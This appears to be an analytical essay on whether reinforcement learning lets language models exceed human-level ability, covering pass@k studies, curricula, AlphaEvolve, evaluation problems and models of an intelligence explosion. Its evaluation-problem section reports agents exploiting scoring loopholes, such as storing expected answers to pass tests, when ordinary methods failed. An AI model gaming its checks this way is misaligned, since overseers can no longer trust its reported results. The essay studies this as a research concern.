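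AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison for today's language models, because it also started from human data. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by learning from human games and kept some hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human data did not hold it at human level. It then lost to the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Human data may have held it back somewhat, but the hand-designed features could also explain the difference.

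### Why exploration is expensive for language models

A language model chooses from perhaps 100,000 tokens at every step. If it chose at random, it would write a particular 20-token answer about once in $10^{100}$ attempts, so it would never have a success to learn from. Pretraining solves this by making sensible answers likely enough to appear.

How likely successes need to be depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, the best-of-n formula. With $p = 0.01$, 1,000 attempts give a 99.996% chance of at least one success, and about ten successes on average. With $p = 0.000001$, the chance falls to 0.1%, and reaching a 50% chance would take nearly 700,000 attempts. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that would be about 7 billion tokens for a single problem.

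In practice, training usually makes only a handful of attempts at a problem before adjusting the model. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each attempt's reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation of } r}$$

The reward $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt in eight succeeds, $A$ is 2.6 for that attempt and −0.4 for each failure, so training makes the successful answer more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. A group of eight contains at least one success 7.7% of the time when $p$ is 0.01, and 0.0008% of the time when $p$ is one in a million. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new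 ways of reasoning are the ones that provide no signal.

Pretraining therefore makes exploration practical, but it also determines where the model explores. Suppose a model uses a common method successfully in 10% of its attempts at some type of problem, and an unusual method in 0.1%. In a group of eight attempts, the common method has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, and the unusual one 0.8%. Training will mostly reinforce the common method, and the probability it gains has to come from everything else the model might do, including the unusual method. This does no harm on problems that both methods can solve, but the trained model may do worse than before on problems that only the unusual one can solve.

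### More reliable answers to the same problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this effect by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. With $k=1$ it shows how reliable the model is, and with a large $k$ it gives an idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

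They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, and questions about images. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved on an average attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
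| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt. Given 256 attempts per problem, however, the trained model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the base model. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Results in programming were similar. In a set of about 50 problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

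Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. The evidence for the narrowing is weaker. They tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms on the same 821 problems, and with three of them the trained model matched or very slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts. In the longer run shown in the table, accuracy reached 42.5% on the 2,000 training problems but only 28.3% on new ones, so some of the lost range may come from overfitting to a small training set. But with many attempts allowed, no algorithm produced the clear gain we would expect if the models had learned to solve many new kinds of problem.

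They also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled answers the base model already tended to give. This test covered only two problems, so it adds little evidence.

Distillation from a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A small model trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every value of $k$. But the developers of the strongest model have no better one to distill from. To use distillation as AlphaGo Zero did, they need a way to make their own model temporarily stronger, for instance by giving it more time or a reliable checker.

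Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, reinforcement learning could improve models a great deal. The base model in the table could solve 69% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model solved only 28% on an average attempt. Training it to solve that 69% reliably would more than double its accuracy. An AI research system that always worked as well as it now does on its best attempts might reach expert level without gaining any ability that its base model completely lacked.

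### Lucky guesses

Results at high values of $k$ are weaker evidence in mathematics, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries, and a model that can rule out most of the numbers would need far fewer tries for the same chance.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such guesses explain much of the base models' success. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every value of $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems,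 which the base model could not have memorised because they came out after its training data ended.

They also show how a check on the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, unsound reasoning does so 10% of the time, and a fifth of the attempts are sound. The average reward is

$$0.2\times0.9 + 0.8\times0.1 = 0.26$$

Sound attempts score 0.9 on average, above 0.26, and unsound ones score 0.1. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, though it will sometimes reward a lucky guess. The proof assumes that each group contains both successes and failures, so it doesn't apply to problems the model never solves.

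Wen and colleagues' result has limits. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used a model with 8 billion weights to judge the reasoning. It still made mistakes, although they had it check each solution several times and inspected some of its decisions on the hardest problems. They also tested few trained models. The advantage was much less apparent on two easier sets of problems, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics questions. This may be because the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

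Yue and colleagues had looked for lucky guesses too. They read the successful solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the hardest AIME problems, they found one for 5 of the base model's 6 and 4 of the trained model's 6. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing isn't the whole explanation. Programming results are also evidence against guessing, since hardly any program passes a full set of tests by luck.

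Other programming results point the opposite way. Wen and colleagues report that the developers of AceReason-Nemotron found that reinforcement learning improved results for values of $k$ up to 1,024, with a lasting advantage on a recent set of programming problems. The disagreement therefore seems to depend on the model, the problems and the training, as well as on how mathematical answers are marked.

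Wen and colleagues' own training run shows how hard it is to tell a new ability from a rare one. They labelled a problem as hard if the base model failed all 64 attempts at it, and during training the model began to solve some of these too. It may have learned something new, but the base model could already have been able to solve many of the "hard" problems occasionally, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

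### Building up to harder problems

Longer and broader training might give a different result. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning produced new patterns of reasoning. They suggest that earlier experiments covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the models really began to explore. Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* also reports some decline in performance at high $k$.

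*The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes the disagreement as partly about subject matter. On one view, base models overtake trained ones only in specialised subjects that pretraining has covered well, and reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere. This fits the exploration arithmetic. A model pretrained on millions of worked algebra solutions will probably find every method it could use within a thousand attempts, but it may have more left to learn about a new kind of logic puzzle that its training text barely covers. *The Invisible Leash* itself concludes that the usual training recipe mainly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve. It also doubts that the recipe could produce advanced reasoning in every model, and gives GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as an extreme case.

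But a model doesn't have to find a whole solution by luck if it can first learn the parts. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will solve the problem once in a million attempts, which is too rare for training to find. Now suppose the developer first trains it on problems that need only one of the steps, until it gets each step right half of the time. A full solution then has a probability of

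$$0.5^3 = 12.5\%$$

The model now has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of eight attempts, so training on the full problem can begin. Once it gets each step right 90% of the time, it can solve 35% of ten-step problems. The base model would have solved such a problem once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that reinforcement learning needs outside structure, such as a curriculum of gradually harder problems, before the rewards can teach a model anything about problems it never solves. In Go, self-play supplies a curriculum automatically, because the opponent gets stronger too. In other subjects, someone has to find or write the intermediate problems. A curriculum can't help with a step that the model never gets right, such as one that depends on a concept it doesn't have.

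Whether a model that learns this way has gained a new ability depends partly on the definition. For an intelligence explosion, it matters more whether the model can do things that it previously could not do in any practical number of attempts. The three-step example would count, though the base model already had all of its parts. If an ability were new only when the base model had no chance of producing a correct solution, no training could ever add one, because a base model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution.

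The dispute was still open in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) accepts the finding that standard training often makes models more reliable without extending what they can solve, and tries to overcome that limit. A revised version of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites 2026 work by Morris and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning may do more to activate abilities latent in the base model than to add new knowledge. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, while training on progressively harder problems may enable them to solve new ones.

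This conclusion may not apply to frontier models. Wen and colleagues point out that the cost of reinforcement learning has kept most of these studies to models of up to 32 billion weights. The leading companies train larger models on far more problems, and they don't usually release the base models that outsiders would need for the comparison.

### New results in mathematics

However, frontier models have produced results that were not in any human text, such as the disproof of Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture. The disproof is better evidence than a routine new theorem because mathematicians had decades to settle the conjecture.

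In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Genewein and colleagues mention that many of them come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

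A Lean proof is about as secure as evidence of this kind can be, but it shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had proved it before. The difficulty of the question also matters, because mathematics has many open questions that no one has spent much time on, and a competent specialist could answer some of them in a few weeks. Hundreds of correct answers to such questions would show that the model can do original work at an expert's level, but not that it can do what experts can't.

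OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations would be stronger evidence if it is correct. These equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues describe OpenAI's result as a proof that this can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid. Their source is OpenAI, so the proof remains the developer's claim until specialists confirm it independently.

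They list several other results whose status varies. One is a proposed proof, formalised in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Others are "candidate refutations" of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief that certain logic problems can't be solved quickly. These refutations are more likely than usual to contain a mistake, because they contradict what most computer scientists believe.

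Outside mathematics, OpenAI reports that its systems found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let an ordinary user take control of the computer. Such flaws are also fairly easy to check, because a test can show whether an attack works. They were presumably new to Linux's maintainers, but finding them may have taken patience and familiar techniques more than any new skill.

None of these results shows that reinforcement learning added abilities that human data lacks. A model can also reach new truths by combining facts from different people, or by making thousands of attempts and keeping one that passes a check. OpenAI could test these explanations by giving the base model the same problems, number of attempts and proof checker. If the base model also found the proofs, reinforcement learning would only have reduced the compute needed to find them.

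This distinction matters less for the imitation ceiling than for the dispute about training. A developer can use pretraining, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and a proof checker together. If the whole system proves theorems that the best mathematicians have tried and failed to prove, then human data has not limited it to human-level mathematics, whichever part made the difference. The Erdős result suggests that this has begun to happen, at least where a proof can be checked.

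### A disputed discovery in biology

It is harder to tell where a discovery came from when people and AI systems work on it together. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Claude had contributed to a finding about enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the same system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

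If the Copenhagen group is right, the central information came from people, though it was not in any published text. Claude may still have made a useful connection or saved the researchers time. Laboratory tests could establish whether the enzyme system works as described, but they would take far longer than running a proof checker. They also couldn't show who had the idea, which would require a record of what the researchers told Claude and what it proposed before they told it.

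## Whether AI research gives the feedback that such learning needs

Some tasks in AI research are as easy to score as a formal proof, so a model could practice them thousands of times a day, while others take years to give a clear result. How much reinforcement learning can improve a model at AI research depends on how much of the field's progress comes from tasks with quick, clear feedback.

### From program speed to research direction

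Making a program faster gives the best feedback. AI models rely on kernels, short programs that do the basic calculations on a chip. A computer can check that a new version of a kernel still gives the right output and measure how fast it runs. A ten-second test on a rented chip costs less than a cent. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, used tests like these to make a kernel in the company's Gemini models 23% faster. This took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

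A new training method takes longer to judge. Researchers can test whether it lowers the loss of a small model. In a public contest that began in 2024, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The starting program took 45 minutes, or six chip-hours, which cost around $15 to rent. Within about a year the record was below three minutes. The score is exact but only partly informative about large models. Muon, a method of adjusting weights that set records in the contest, later helped the Chinese company Moonshot AI train a model with a trillion weights. But the transformer might have looked unimpressive in such a test, since much of its advantage appears only at large scale.

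Feedback at frontier scale is slow and very expensive. Meta reported that its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours of H100 time to train. At $2 an hour that is more than $60 million, and 16,000 chips would need about 80 days. The same chip time would be enough for five million of the contest's original runs. A second run for comparison would double the cost, so a company usually puts many changes into one run and sees how well they work together. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said in September 2026 that he hoped the benefits of using AI in research would show in Gemini 4, the company's largest pretraining run so far, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. But a good result wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from AI's help.

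It can take decades to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published a method for training neural networks with several layers. Many researchers took the approach seriously only after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. For much of those 26 years, poor results could have meant either that the idea was wrong or that computers were too slow. Many people spent a large part of their careers on this work, and nobody can say how much of that time went into testing that one idea. The field makes few choices this big, so a model can't learn from thousands of them.

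### What AlphaEvolve has improved

AlphaEvolve is the strongest example of what AI can do when feedback is fast and exact. A user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a way to score the results. Gemini models then propose changes to the program. A fast model produces a wide range of ideas, and a more powerful one makes fewer but better suggestions. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, stores it in a database, and uses the most promising versions to prompt the models in the next round. It made 15 successive changes to develop one program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices. The models' weights stay the same throughout, so this is a search guided by scores, though a developer could later train a model on the best results.

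Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) lists several improvements to the company's own computing.

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Result |
|---|---|
| Scheduling of tasks in Google's data centres | recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide |
| A matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a widely used kernel in transformers | up to 32.5% faster |
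| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | removed unnecessary bits from a design that engineers had already optimised heavily |

The second row shows how little speeding up one part of training may speed up the whole. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of training time, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of it, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved no more than that. If software efficiency triples every year, which is a common estimate, a 1% gain equals about three days of ordinary progress.

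On the other hand, 110 separate gains of 1% multiply to a threefold improvement. Genewein and colleagues note that past gains in training efficiency came largely from many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If that continues, a system that finds many small improvements could speed up AI progress a good deal without making a breakthrough.

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the system also helped find better rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is far bigger than the 1% for Gemini, perhaps because Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from their own training. All these figures come from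 Google DeepMind, which presumably chose its best examples.

The two-day figure may also leave out a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery and spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing early results. Writing a good scoring rule can therefore be research in itself, even if feedback can be fast afterwards.

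Formal proof can give exact feedback on programs that can't yet be run. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how teams of AI agents looked for ways to simulate fusion and chemistry on quantum computers with fewer computing resources. No existing machine could run the resulting circuits, so the agents had to prove each result in Lean before adding it to a shared notebook. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that the resources needed for one fusion circuit fell by a factor of 11.8. The researchers give some of the credit to their own knowledge of quantum algorithms and the way they organised the teams. Proof works here because mathematics determines what a circuit does and what resources it needs. No comparable theory lets anyone prove that a new training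 method will produce a more capable model.

To get feedback on training methods, agents have to run experiments, and Google has begun to let them. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) reported in December that agents now control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini. In some parts of the research process, they test hypotheses, train small trial models and evaluate the results without human help. No automatic process produces the next version of Gemini yet. Google DeepMind has also presented Dream-RSI, which builds simulators from records of past searches. According to Playtech, agents can use these to try thousands of search strategies without repeating the expensive experiments. The simulators are probably most reliable for ideas similar to those in the records, and less useful for really new ones.

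### The evaluation problem

Even a score that is available quickly is useful only while a higher score means a better result. Genewein and colleagues use the term "evaluation problem" for the difficulty of designing scores that measure general intelligence, keep up with rapidly improving systems, and still work when those systems surpass people. They think that without such scores, recursive self-improvement might stall or even make the systems worse.

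As in best-of-n sampling, selecting the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the true values of changes to a training method follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the test adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. An AI system tries many changes and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Changes tried | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
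|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Trying more changes still helps, but the more changes are tried, the more the winner's score overstates its value. Researchers can detect this error by retesting the winner on new data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search closed about half of the gap between a simple probe's errors and the best possible performance. But results on data held back from the search lagged behind the score that AlphaEvolve was improving. The researchers had to work out why, fix the setup and run the search again.

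A loophole in the scoring is worse than random error, because a second test with the same scorer will give the same wrong result. A timing test might accept a program that stores the expected answers instead of calculating them. Designers check for the tricks they expect, so a strong search is likely to find one they didn't expect. Genewein and colleagues report that groups of agents have already used such tricks when ordinary methods failed.

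At present, someone who distrusts a score can usually check the work themselves. That becomes harder when AI systems produce work faster than people can read it, and may be impossible when no human understands it well enough to judge. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could create new tests automatically, for instance by having one system set problems for another. The first system might multiply two large prime numbers and ask the second to recover them. The answer is easy to check even if no human could find it, but success would only show skill at factoring. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows how to build a practical set of tests that measures general superhuman intelligence.

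The other approach is to score systems on open-ended goals such as scientific progress. This would measure something closer to what people want, but successes would be rare and the feedback slow and noisy, as it is for research directions. An AI company can largely avoid the evaluation problem with careful checks when it wants a faster kernel, but not so easily when it wants to know whether its new model would be a better researcher than the old one.

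### Would skill at AI research carry over to other work?

AI research still gives better feedback than most fields. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028, and they doubt that people can write useful demonstrations for superhuman systems. They think AI research, like mathematics and coding, may let models learn from their own attempts instead, because agents can quickly test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. Feedback in biology and many other fields is slower, noisier or more expensive, so an intelligence explosion could produce systems that are superhuman at AI research and much weaker elsewhere.

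Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this is what would happen. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects AI systems in an isolated data centre to get better and better scores on their tests without becoming generally superintelligent. His argument has four steps:

- Models become good at what they practise. AI can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses.
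- AI companies lack the data for practising most kinds of work. People leave behind the code they write, but for most jobs there are only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.
- Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help when there is no relevant data to learn from.
- Simulation can't replace the missing data. The systems couldn't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job was accurate, and some facts, such as how customers will respond to a new product, don't exist until someone tries to sell it.

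Reed concludes that AI won't become superintelligent in most fields until companies have deployed it throughout the economy and collected data there. He doesn't deny that automated research could rapidly improve AI's performance at coding and AI research.

In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought replies that the systems wouldn't need to know every job when they left the data centre. Automated researchers could first find a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does, then use it to learn each job from a modest number of examples. Forethought accepts that a trained network often does badly outside its training data. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the algorithm that trained it can train another network to play Go.

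Forethought also has a plan for testing such algorithms without needing the whole economy. Researchers could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learned very different digital tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft or using old government computer systems. They would keep only algorithms that worked on both, and try those on a few real-world jobs. This partly answers Reed's objection that nobody can develop a general learning algorithm without a varied set of problems. The plan depends on digital tasks being varied enough and on the systems having access to some real work.

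### Can AI learn from much less data?

People show that learning from far less text is possible. Forethought puts the difference between people and language models at five to six orders of magnitude. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 150 million words, or roughly 200 million tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets 75,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since people also learn from seeing and doing, and start with brains shaped by evolution.

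There is less evidence that AI systems are closing this gap. Reed cites two researchers, Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, for the view that most of the gains in training efficiency came from better data rather than better algorithms. Forethought finds it plausible that data quality explains a large part of these gains, and says it is unclear how much less data language models need than they used to. Forethought therefore can't simply extend an existing trend, and its prediction depends mainly on the human example and on how much research an explosion would bring.

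Forethought finds in-context learning more promising. A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, and it needs far fewer examples this way than in training. But models can't yet learn this way as flexibly or over as long a period as people can. Forethought expects fixing this would require models to reason in internal representations instead of words, and perhaps a design change as large as the introduction of the transformer.

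The claim that learning algorithms carry over to new fields has better support. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and controlling robots. DeepMind's early Atari method fits Forethought's distinction, because the same algorithm learned each game but needed a new network every time. However, these algorithms succeeded where the new task supplied the kind of data they needed. AlphaZero's approach, for example, couldn't handle chance or hidden cards. An algorithm that learns quickly from clear scores might do badly in a job where success is hard to define.

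Reed's remaining point is that no algorithm can learn from data that doesn't exist. Forethought proposes having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras, which would produce more than 300 years of experience in four months. The recordings should teach an AI system how people do the job. They would be less useful for teaching it to do the job much better than people do, because they wouldn't show the results of approaches that none of the workers tried. To learn those results, the system would have to try the approaches itself and wait to see what happens, as Reed says.

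Companies might also refuse to share recordings that reveal their competitive advantages. Forethought thinks exclusive contracts could solve this, and guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion. Both sides therefore expect AI to need real-world data, and disagree mainly about how much it would need and how quickly it could get it.

Models' need for a lot of data could also slow AI research. Today's models have learned about the transformer from millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI system invented a replacement, models would at first have only that system's notes to learn from. Forethought calls the loss of skill a "paradigm tax", and suggests that a model that equals human researchers on familiar methods might fall behind them on methods it had invented itself. Developers could have models write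 many varied examples for each new method, but this would take time and computing power. One reader of the essay commented that progress may not accelerate until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because research taste has to keep up with a changing field.

### From tasks with a check to tasks without one

Reed's first step would be much weaker if training on checkable tasks greatly improved other skills, but his evidence suggests that the improvement carries over only partly. In the SWE-bench test, models try to fix real faults in software, and an automatic grader decides whether each fix works. Reed reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass. That still leaves a useful success rate, but one much lower than the automatic score implies. Maintainers also care whether code is clear and easy to change later, which the automatic grader may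 not measure.

Reed also points to how companies now build tasks for reinforcement learning. According to Mechanize, which makes such tasks, a single engineer spends about a week on each one, aiming to correct one weakness in a frontier model. If skills carried over easily, developers would need fewer of these tasks. This is weaker evidence, because even a model that generalised well might improve enough from a week's work to justify the cost. But Forethought, on the other side of the dispute, agrees that the carry-over from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited.

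Claude Fable 5's weak score on the TASTE benchmark also suggests that a frontier model trained heavily on checkable problems can still be a mediocre judge of research proposals. Google also seems unwilling to rely on self-generated data alone. According to GoogleWatchBlog, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that Gemini's training includes searching for strategies that people never wrote down, but that the company will keep using human data so that its models stay useful and understand how people want to work.

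In AI research, developers may not have to rely much on such transfer, because they can observe their own researchers at work, see where an AI system goes wrong, and design training for that weakness. The small models that learned to predict which research ideas would do better show that even some questions of judgement can be checked once enough results have been recorded. This should work best for choices that researchers make often and can test within days. Choices about the direction of a whole field will still provide few examples to learn from, so an AI system will have to make them with judgement it acquired mostly on smaller questions.

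## How a ceiling at expert level would change the explosion

If AI systems' judgement never gets better than a good human researcher's, the growth equation still allows progress to accelerate, because its feedback comes from software efficiency. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is cleverer than before. Ord therefore thinks the equation describes an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. A firm ceiling would remove that option and leave only the labour explosion.

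### More researchers or better ones

A labour explosion could still be very large. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, ten doublings of efficiency take 2.9 years and turn 10,000 expert-level copies into 10 million. The historical estimates of $r$ may suit this case particularly well, because they come from people improving software, who became more numerous over the years but not noticeably more intelligent. A ceiling might also increase the number of copies. Developers have often used efficiency gains to build larger models, but they would have less reason to if larger models were no better at research.

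*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which progress starts to amplify itself when the feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of research. This need not happen at any particular level of ability.

The growth equation awkwardly implies, though, that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. According to the equation, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

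Tadepalli avoids this by dividing research into many tasks. In his model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power. Progress keeps accelerating only if both rise fast enough. If only efficiency rises, AI needs very little computing power to finish its own tasks, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability rises, the chips run the same number of automated researchers, spread over more kinds of work. Even if those researchers can do every task, their number stays the same while ideas keep getting harder to find.

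Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the share of work that only people can do would fall from 10% to 2% in about eight months. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software, so the same fall would take about seventeen months if computing power stopped growing.

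This method assumes that longer tasks are harder. A week of fixing small bugs counts the same as a week spent finding one new idea, although an imitation ceiling would affect them very differently. Slow growth in efficiency alone prevented an explosion in 37% of Tadepalli's simulations, and slow growth in capability alone did so in 7%. That is weak evidence against a ceiling, because the horizon was still rising steeply in the data he used. He also counts better work on the same task as a gain in efficiency, so a ceiling on quality would slow growth in both efficiency and capability.

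### Work above the ceiling

Amdahl's law also limits the speed-up when AI can't do some of the work. Suppose a share $s$ of researchers' time goes to work above the ceiling, which stays at human speed. If AI makes all the other work $k$ times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

However large $k$ becomes, the speed-up can't exceed $1/s$.

| Speed-up of the other work | If 10% stays at human speed | If 2% stays at human speed |
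|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 8.5 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 34 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 48 times |
| No limit | 10 times | 50 times |

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law in the same way, with the novel part of a project setting the limit.

The true limit could be lower than $1/s$ if few people can do the remaining work. Suppose only the best fifth of researchers can do the hardest tenth of the work, and they already spend half their time on it. If AI takes over everything else they do, they can spend at most twice as long on that tenth, so research goes at most twice as fast.

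It could also be much higher, because $1/s$ assumes that no amount of other work can make up for a shortage of the hardest kind. Sometimes it can. A thousand cheap experiments might partly replace the insight that would have shown which one to run. In Tadepalli's model, the limit on research effort is

$$\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily one research task can replace another. With $\sigma$ at zero, this is $1/s$. With his baseline of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times the original effort if people do 10% of the work, and about 23,000 times if they do 2%. He took 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation and considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible, so the true limit is very uncertain.

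Even with a high limit, progress would eventually stop accelerating. The table below uses the strict limit of $1/s$, with $\lambda$ still at 0.7 and $\beta$ at 0.5. It assumes that AI does everything under the ceiling instantly and that software efficiency was doubling every six months beforehand. The number of human researchers and their share of the work stay fixed.

| | People still do 10% | People still do 2% |
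|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in progress | 5 times | 15 times |
| Doublings of efficiency in the first year (2 at the old pace) | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| Time until progress falls back to the old pace | 14 months | 16 months |
| Software efficiency by then | 25 times higher | 240 times higher |

The initial speed-ups are smaller than 10 and 50 because some of the extra research effort is duplicated. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. With 2% of the work above the ceiling, the first year would still bring roughly three and a half years of progress, a brief intelligence explosion before the slowdown.

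### If the human share keeps shrinking

For acceleration to last, AI has to keep taking over more of the remaining work. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, research effort must rise by a factor of 1.64 each time efficiency doubles just to keep the pace steady. If the limit on effort is $1/s$, where $s$ is the human share, then $s$ has to fall by at least 39% per doubling. With $\sigma$ at 0.61, a fall of 18% is enough. AI research therefore never has to be fully automated, but a fixed ceiling would eventually stop the human share from falling.

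*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds much the same in a model of the whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

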